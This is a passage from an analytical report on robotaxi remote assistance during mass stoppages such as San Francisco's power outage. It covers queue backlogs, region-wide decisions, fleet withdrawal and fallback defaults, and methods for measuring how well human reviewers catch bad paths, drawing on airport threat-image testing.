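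The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo vehicles blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The SFMTA believes staff recorded too few incidents because they were dealing with the emergency. It also warns that the effects of stalled vehicles are hard to separate from those of the outage. The vehicle at the substation blocked traffic more than two hours before requests surged, so a queue of requests probably doesn't explain it.

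Waymo's hotline for emergency services also broke down. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. A centre should give the hotline its own staff, because the same event can lead vehicles and emergency services to call at the same time.

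### How quickly a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates for that evening, so the following example uses invented ones. A centre has 60 reviewers, and each review takes 45 seconds. They can clear:

60 × 3,600 / 45 = 4,800 requests an hour

A fleet of 4,000 vehicles normally sends 4,000 requests an hour, which the centre can handle. A blackout then adds 3,200 requests an hour from vehicles at dark signals, for a total of 7,200. The queue grows by 2,400 an hour, so 1,200 requests are waiting after half an hour. The newest must wait for all the others:

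1,200 / 4,800 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes

If the surge ends at that moment, the reviewers can work through the backlog at only 800 requests an hour, so clearing it takes another hour and a half, three times as long as the surge lasted. Suspending passenger service doesn't bring immediate relief either, because cars still on the road may have to cross dark junctions to reach the depot. This may be one reason most of the city's reports came after Waymo suspended service.

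Stalled vehicles can also generate more requests by blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If each request causes an average of *k* further requests from vehicles stuck behind, the total is the original number divided by (1 − *k*). At the normal 4,000 requests an hour, a *k* of only 1/6 would raise the total to 4,800, the centre's full capacity.

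The order of answers matters. If three robotaxis stand in a line, answering the last two first wastes two reviews because neither can move. The software should put the front vehicle's request first and cancel the others if those vehicles can then drive on. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning excess requests can cause spiralling delays. According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational issues, but it gave few details.

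### Alerts and extra staff

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, requests rise from about 67 to 120 a minute. The normal rate varies randomly by only about 8 a minute, so an alert set at 100 would trigger within about a minute. By then, 40 requests would be waiting and the newest would be delayed by 30 seconds, which is much easier to fix than a 15-minute delay.

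An alert triggered by the cause of a surge would come even earlier. Waymo's vehicles detected dark traffic signals around noon, five hours before the surge in requests. A centre could start preparing once several neighbouring signals go dark, even if reviewers are still keeping up. But an alert doesn't clear any requests by itself, so the company has to decide beforehand who will act on it and what they may do.

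Adding reviewers is the most obvious response, but it is slow. Handling 7,200 requests an hour keeps 90 reviewers busy on average and would require a staff of about 100 under the square-root rule. If 40 more reviewers arrive half an hour into the surge, the centre can clear 8,000 requests an hour and then needs an hour and a half to remove the backlog. Keeping those 40 on duty every day would be expensive, and training takes two months at Motional, so a company could not hire them during an emergency. It could train office staff to answer one simple type of question and call them in when needed.

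### One decision for a whole region

The most important change Waymo reports is that it can now mark a region as being without power, which gives its vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that vehicles at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo explains that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet.

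In the example, the regional decision replaces 3,200 reviews an hour, which would take 40 hours of staff time. It can also clear the dark-signal requests already in the queue, leaving about 670 other requests. The next table compares the remedies, assuming the blackout continues and each remedy takes full effect after half an hour.

| Remedy | Requests arriving per hour | Time to clear the backlog |
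|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | Never |
| 40 more reviewers | 7,200 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Half the vehicles withdrawn | 3,600 | 1 hour |
| Regional decision | 4,000 | 50 minutes |
| Regional decision and half the vehicles withdrawn | 2,000 | About 15 minutes |

Replacing separate reviews with a single regional decision saves work but concentrates errors. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of dark-signal requests. With separate reviews, that would mean about 32 wrong confirmations an hour, scattered across the city. A single regional decision with the same error rate will usually cause none, but if it is wrong, the mistake applies to all 3,200 crossings an hour, 100 times as many, until somebody withdraws it. The average number of errors is the same under both approaches.

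One likely error is a misdrawn boundary. Suppose someone draws the region too wide and includes 40 junctions that still have power. Vehicles cross them 5,000 times that evening and mistake a lit signal for a dark one once in 1,000 crossings. Five vehicles then treat a working signal as a four-way stop and may enter on red while cross traffic has a green light. A reviewer might have caught some of those misreadings, but under the regional decision the vehicles don't ask for review.

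Because the company makes this decision only once, it has time to check the decision carefully. Two people could compare the region with the electricity company's outage map and with recent pictures from several junctions. A few vehicles could try the instruction before the rest receive it. The decision should expire after a short time, since power returns street by street. Staff also need a way to cancel it immediately.

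The decision should establish only that the power is out, and each vehicle should still check for crossing traffic and pedestrians. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. A vehicle that sees someone in the road giving hand signals should still ask a remote human.

### Taking vehicles off the road

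Withdrawing vehicles, sometimes called load shedding, works whatever caused the excess requests, even if the engineers did not foresee it. The company in the example has to withdraw a third of its vehicles to cut requests from 7,200 an hour to the 4,800 that reviewers can handle, and more than a third to reduce the backlog.

This helps less once the cars are on the road. A car carrying a passenger has to finish the trip or find a safe place to stop, and every car leaving the area adds traffic. During the blackout, Waymo told its vehicles to park and returned them to depots in waves. This was sensible because sending them all back at once would have filled the same dark junctions. A company can reduce the fleet more easily before a forecast storm or planned event, when the cars are still in the depot.

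### When no answer comes

All these remedies can fail, so the vehicle needs a default for requests that nobody answers. In the blackout, some vehicles defaulted to staying at the junction. Smith says a vehicle that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably not Level 4. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere no longer qualifies.

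A time limit prevents the queue from growing indefinitely. If vehicles in the example cancel their requests after one minute and follow the default, none waits longer than that. The reviewers still answer 4,800 of the 7,200 requests an hour, and vehicles use the default for the other 2,400. The default must therefore be safe enough to use thousands of times in an evening, and it should depend on the question.

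| Unanswered question | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
| Is this signal dark? The cameras see it clearly | Treat it as a four-way stop |
| Is this signal dark? The view is poor | Pull over before the junction |
| Are the school bus's signals active? | Stay stopped |
| Is someone under the vehicle after a collision? | Stay still and call emergency services |

Only the first default lets the vehicle make the manoeuvre it asked about. The vehicle should ask before entering the junction, because a car that stops halfway across has nowhere safe to wait.

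### Later mass stoppages

The largest 2026 stoppage described here happened in Wuhan on 31 March, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was injured, though local media said some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the company had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles operating in the city.

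The column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) blames a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform for stopping the vehicles where they were, and reports several rear-end collisions. The police attributed the outage only to a "system failure", so the column's explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, neither extra reviewers nor a regional message could have reached the vehicles, but a default stored on board would still have worked. The column says that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, requires vehicles to cope by themselves when communication or remote assistance fails. China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

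San Francisco had another mass stoppage after the fireworks on 4 July. Dozens of Waymo vehicles were stranded in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A faster answer from a remote reviewer could not have moved the cars with empty batteries. Lautier reports in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* that Waymo had reduced service near the waterfront and sent a representative to the city's emergency centre. But tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

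Flooding caused more trouble on 18 November. Waymo says it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least two vehicles still got stuck, and one blocked a junction (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The company then paused service at around 11 am. Before the next storms, it stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping all service, the most extreme form of load shedding, prevents stranded taxis but leaves passengers without the service for as long as the bad weather lasts.

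None of these events tests Waymo's regional decision, because their reported causes were crowds, floods and a failure at another company. The two November pauses suggest that Waymo now withdraws vehicles sooner. It is harder to tell whether stops have become shorter, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose how long its vehicles had blocked traffic in the blackout. It also declined to say how many agents it has per vehicle or when it would add capacity. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) says the company still redacts the length of stoppages from the public versions of its reports to the state.

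## Testing the reviewers and removing approvals that do not help

Marking a region as without power lets Waymo replace thousands of confirmations with one decision. Before a company drops that many reviews, it should know how many bad paths they were catching. Approval rates and overall accuracy are easy to collect but measure this poorly. If 1% of proposals are bad, a reviewer who accepts everything is 99% accurate without catching any of them.

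### Sensitivity and bias

Two rates are more useful: the catch rate, and the share of acceptable paths that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements, uses them to separate sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer distinguishes bad paths from acceptable ones. Bias is how far the reviewer leans towards approving or refusing when the evidence is unclear. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual formula for sensitivity:

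d′ = z(catch rate) − z(mistaken-refusal rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A common measure of bias uses the same two values:

bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(mistaken-refusal rate)]

A positive result means the reviewer leans towards approval. The table compares four invented reviewers who each judge the same 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad.

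| Reviewer | Catch rate | Mistaken refusals | Accuracy | Approval rate | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 100% | – | – |
| Lenient | 59% | 1% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Observant | 90% | 1% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The reviewer who accepts everything has the best accuracy. The lenient and observant reviewers have almost the same approval rate, but the lenient one approves four times as many bad paths. The strict reviewer has the worst accuracy, but their errors cost less than the lenient reviewer's. At the earlier costs of $5 per mistaken refusal and $50,000 per bad path approved, the strict reviewer's errors cost about $50,500 and the lenient reviewer's about $205,000.

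Low sensitivity and a lenient bias also need different remedies. In an experiment, Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport security officers to report threats more readily. Eye tracking indicated that this changed the officers' decisions but not how they searched. A centre could similarly tell a lenient reviewer to refuse paths on weaker suspicion, but a reviewer who doesn't notice the trench needs training or a better picture.

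The same experiment exposed a weakness in d′, which fell when the officers became readier to report threats, as if they had become worse at the task. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. After a second experiment with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues recommended also calculating an adjusted measure:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(mistaken-refusal rate)], with s = 0.5

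On this measure, the strict reviewer scores 2.4 and the lenient one 1.8, so they no longer look equally good. The right value of *s* for driving paths is unknown, so a centre should report the two raw rates alongside any combined score.

### Planting known faults

In the most direct test, engineers add recordings in which the planner proposed a bad path to the reviewers' ordinary queue, presented like any other request. The software must intercept the reviewer's answer so that it never reaches a vehicle. The centre should also include recordings of good paths so that it can measure mistaken refusals under the same conditions.

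Companies already have suitable material for testing reviewers. Waymo's letter describes training agents with playback of real recorded events, and May Mobility turns interactions that an agent could have handled better into simulations. But a separate exam in which half of the paths are bad would probably overstate the share of bad paths that reviewers catch at work, where bad paths are rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains this low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare but also raise fewer false alarms.

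If a reviewer misses a share *m* of faults, the chance of catching all *n* planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 planted faults, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A centre whose reviewers catch all 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. If they miss three, that limit rises to about 2.6%. If they catch 240, the measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 75% and 84%.

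These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Testing reviewers on 300 open trenches doesn't measure how often they misread school-bus signals, so each serious type of fault needs its own sample.

A reviewer who takes 45 seconds per request and is busy 70% of the time handles about 390 requests in seven hours. If 2% of those are planted faults, the reviewer sees about eight per shift and needs 38 shifts to see 300. Fifty reviewers together would see that many in one shift. A centre can measure its overall catch rate in a day, but needs about two months to measure one person's.

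### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used this method for years under the name threat image projection. The software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In the European Union, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

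The largest study described here is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags. Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the differences between scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has:

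new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This formula closely matched the airport's data. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but decisions about a person's job require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

| Planted images needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |

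The requirement doubled because the average score rose and most screeners scored close together near the top. They may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which. A remote centre that keeps reusing the same recordings would have the same difficulty, and should retire recordings in which nearly everyone catches the problem.

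The study also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A planted-fault score is therefore useful for comparing reviewers or following a trend, but it probably overstates how many real faults they catch.

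One reason may be that the planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for signs of editing instead of threats. This is a reason for a remote centre to use genuine planner errors rather than draw false paths onto old video.

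The airport data also lack a proper false-alarm rate, because the system counted rejected bags only in total, and many of those were rejected for oversized liquids, not imagined weapons. Feedback can also mislead screeners who report a threat. If they learn that the system planted none, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A remote centre should therefore make a reviewer's refusal final before revealing whether the case was a test.

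Planting faults achieves little if nobody analyses the results. GAO (2016), the audit office of Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete planted-image results from airports and analyse them nationally, and the TSA agreed. The public version of GAO's *Aviation Security* omits the results of covert tests, so the public still can't judge how well TSA screeners perform.

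### Blind second review

Planted faults test reviewers only on the errors that engineers thought to plant. To find other errors, a centre can have a second person judge a random sample of real requests without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Senior staff then use the full recording to examine the cases where the two disagree.

The overlap between two reviewers' refusals gives an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same proposals. The second correctly refuses 20 bad paths, and the first also refused 15 of them. The first reviewer's catch rate is then about 15 / 20, or 75%. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the true rate is lower, because those 20 paths include too few of the ones the first reviewer misses.

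Such a sample has to be large because bad approvals are rare. If 1 approval in 1,000 is bad, a second reviewer who checks 100 a week will see about one every ten weeks. The centre can find errors faster by adding cases that are more likely to contain them, such as approvals given in two seconds or manoeuvres the ADS later abandoned. It should keep those extra cases out of its estimate of the overall error rate.

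### Comparing the answer with the vehicle's own choice

A reviewer who catches most bad paths may still add nothing if the vehicle would have avoided the same ones without help. For the third test, engineers therefore record what the ADS would have done if nobody had answered, including any last-second check or decision to stay stopped. They can simulate this from the recording, and experts can judge the outcomes with and without the reviewer's answer. The next table uses invented results for 10,000 requests.

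| | Vehicle alone would have acted acceptably | Vehicle alone would have acted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outcome with the reviewer | 9,940 | 30 |
| Bad outcome with the reviewer | 10 | 20 |

Here the reviews prevented 30 bad outcomes and caused 10, a net gain of 20. At $1 per review and $50,000 per bad outcome, the reviews cost $10,000 and saved $1 million. If they had caused as many bad outcomes as they prevented, the company would have paid for reviews that did not improve safety overall.

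Simulation is the weak part of this test because simulated pedestrians and drivers may not react to the vehicle as real ones would, and any hazard the vehicle didn't record will also be missing from the simulation. Anthropic's test of its coding tool avoided this problem because the human testers and the automatic check judged the same dangerous commands. A robotaxi company could similarly have its reviewers and an automatic check judge the same planted faults.

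### What the companies check

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe a good deal of checking, but none gives a catch rate.

| Company | Checks on reviewers | Working hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Records every session and investigates errors | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Searches a database of interactions; managers watch live work | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
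| Motional | Measures successful completions and the time taken | Not given |
| Nuro | Monitors and audits interactions | Not given |
| Tesla | Audits random help requests, and selected sessions weekly | 7.5 hours of active work; at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Measures correctness and handling time; samples work for quality checks | Shifts of about nine hours |
| Zoox | Tests and audits tacticians; supervisors watch live work | Regular breaks |

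Tesla's random audits are the closest to a second review. Trained leads decide whether the operator took the correct action, but it is unclear from Tesla's letter whether they judge the scene before seeing what the operator did. If they see the operator's action first, they may be inclined to agree with it. Motional's count of successful completions has a different weakness, because it can include a vehicle that passes too close to a cyclist without hitting anyone.

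Waymo decertifies an agent immediately after a mistake, which quickly takes agents who have misunderstood something off live work. But it is a very unreliable way to identify poor agents. If the airport figures applied to Waymo's agents, a single case would have a reliability of about 0.02, so nearly all of the difference between an agent who erred on it and one who didn't would be luck. May Mobility's response fits the evidence better, because it starts by simulating the event and counselling the agent individually, and dismisses the agent only if the problem persists or is severe enough.

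TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance programme included a visit of several days to watch training and daily operations. TÜV SÜD also audited the company's safety case programme, which assembles evidence that its vehicles are safe. Waymo (2025) describes that second audit as a review of policy documents, with interviews and checks on whether staff followed the policies. These audits can show that a company has sound procedures and uses them. The summary of the AVSC best practice, against which TÜV SÜD judged the remote work, lists definitions, triggers, data and training, but no minimum catch rate. An auditor could plant 300 faults during a site visit to measure that rate.

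Planted faults could also help show whether the shift rules matter. According to Interiano, Aurora gives its specialists fatigue training and lets them report tiredness without reprisal, but tired reviewers may not notice their own decline. The company could compare catch rates in the first and last four hours of its 12-hour shifts. It would need about 290 planted faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

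### When to remove, keep or restore a gate

A company should decide whether to remove approvals separately for each narrow class of proposal, such as passing a parked van in daylight on a street with a low speed limit. An average over all requests could hide a dangerous class among many harmless ones. The decision depends on whether the chance of a bad path is above the break-even value calculated earlier, and on how well reviewers catch bad paths.

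| | Reviewers catch most bad paths | Reviewers catch few bad paths |
|---|---|---|
| Bad paths are rarer than the break-even | Remove the gate | Remove the gate |
| Bad paths are more common than the break-even | Keep the gate | Forbid the manoeuvre until the planner or the review improves |

The bottom-right case is the easiest to get wrong. Evidence that reviewers are useless justifies no longer requiring their approval, but it doesn't justify letting the vehicle make a dangerous manoeuvre without it. If the vehicle is already stopped, it should stay where it is or wait for field staff.

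To remove a gate, the company has to show that bad paths are rare, and an uneventful drive is poor proof of that. For a break-even rate of 1 in 36,000, it needs about 108,000 proposals without a bad one, as calculated earlier. If the people judging the proposals catch only 80% of bad paths, it needs 135,000. Judging that many at 45 seconds each takes about 1,690 hours, which is practical for a common manoeuvre but impossible for a rare one. Rare manoeuvres with serious consequences should therefore keep their gates. German law also requires approval for manoeuvres that break traffic rules, whatever the tests find.

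The company can then remove the approval requirement in stages, starting with a random tenth of the proposals in that class. It should keep reviewing a sample afterwards, but sampling finds new faults slowly. Suppose a class has 10,000 proposals a day and a software update raises the rate of bad paths to 1 in 1,000. A 1% sample will contain one bad path every ten days on average, and by then vehicles will have driven about 100 bad paths.

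The company should therefore restore a gate much more readily than it removes one. A planner update, a new city or a change of sensors should bring the gate back until the company has repeated its tests under the new conditions. A single serious event that a reviewer could have prevented should also bring it back. Restoring a gate unnecessarily takes some staff time and causes delays, but restoring it too late can lead to an injury.

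Waymo changed its procedure for confirmations at dark traffic signals only after the blackout. A regularly scheduled test might have identified the confirmation requirement as a candidate for removal earlier.

### Why a falling share of requests is weak evidence

The fall in static obstacles from about 90% to about 6% of Motional's remote interactions looks like a case for removing a gate, and the company credits better lane changes and avoidance. But a share is not a rate. Suppose Motional's vehicles made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. The later share of 6% fits any of these outcomes:

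| Other requests per 1,000 miles by 2026 | Static-obstacle requests | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as before | 0.6 | Down 99% |
| 94 | 6 | Down 93% |
| 1,410 | 90 | None |

The number of static-obstacle requests probably fell, because it could have stayed the same only if all other requests had become 141 times as common. The planner may now handle obstacles well, or it may have stopped detecting when it needs help. The company could find out which by reviewing a random sample of obstacles that the vehicles passed without sending a request.

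### How approvals teach the planner

Each review can also change the planner. Motional uses the drawn paths as training data without further labelling, and it can test an updated model by having it suggest solutions to agents before the vehicles receive it. This is efficient because the remote centre produces examples of the scenes in which the vehicles get stuck.

If approved paths are also used for training, the driving system will learn from the ones reviewers approved carelessly. Suppose 1% of proposals are bad, reviewers mistakenly refuse 2% of the acceptable ones, and every approved path becomes an example of good driving.

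| Catch rate | Bad paths among the training examples |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21% |
| 40% | 0.61% |
| 0% | 1.02% |

If the next planner made bad proposals as often as they occur in these examples, careful review would cut its error rate to about a fifth. Reviewers who caught no bad proposals would make the planner slightly worse, because their mistaken refusals would remove only good examples. The same applies to any type of fault that reviewers never notice, even if they catch every other type.

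Repeated approval can also increase the planner's confidence in a mistake. Suppose it tends to pass parked cars so closely that an opening door would hit the vehicle, and reviewers keep approving because no door happens to open. Training on those approvals raises the planner's scores for such paths. Eventually the planner may stop sending them for review, so the remote centre no longer records the error even though the vehicle keeps passing too close to parked cars.

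A path that a person drew is better training material than one they approved, because the person had to work out where the vehicle should go. An approval only confirms a path the planner already preferred. Motional also uses drawn paths that fail to resolve a situation as examples of what not to do, but a path that gets the vehicle moving can still be unsafe.

A company should therefore label drawn and approved paths separately, and have a second reviewer check a sample of the approvals before using them. It should include refusals in the training data, along with the reasons for them. It must also exclude the faulty paths planted to test reviewers, since any that a reviewer missed would otherwise enter the data as approved. The company needs to test the new planner on scenes that experts have judged without seeing any planner's proposal, because scoring it against past approvals would reward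 it for repeating old mistakes.
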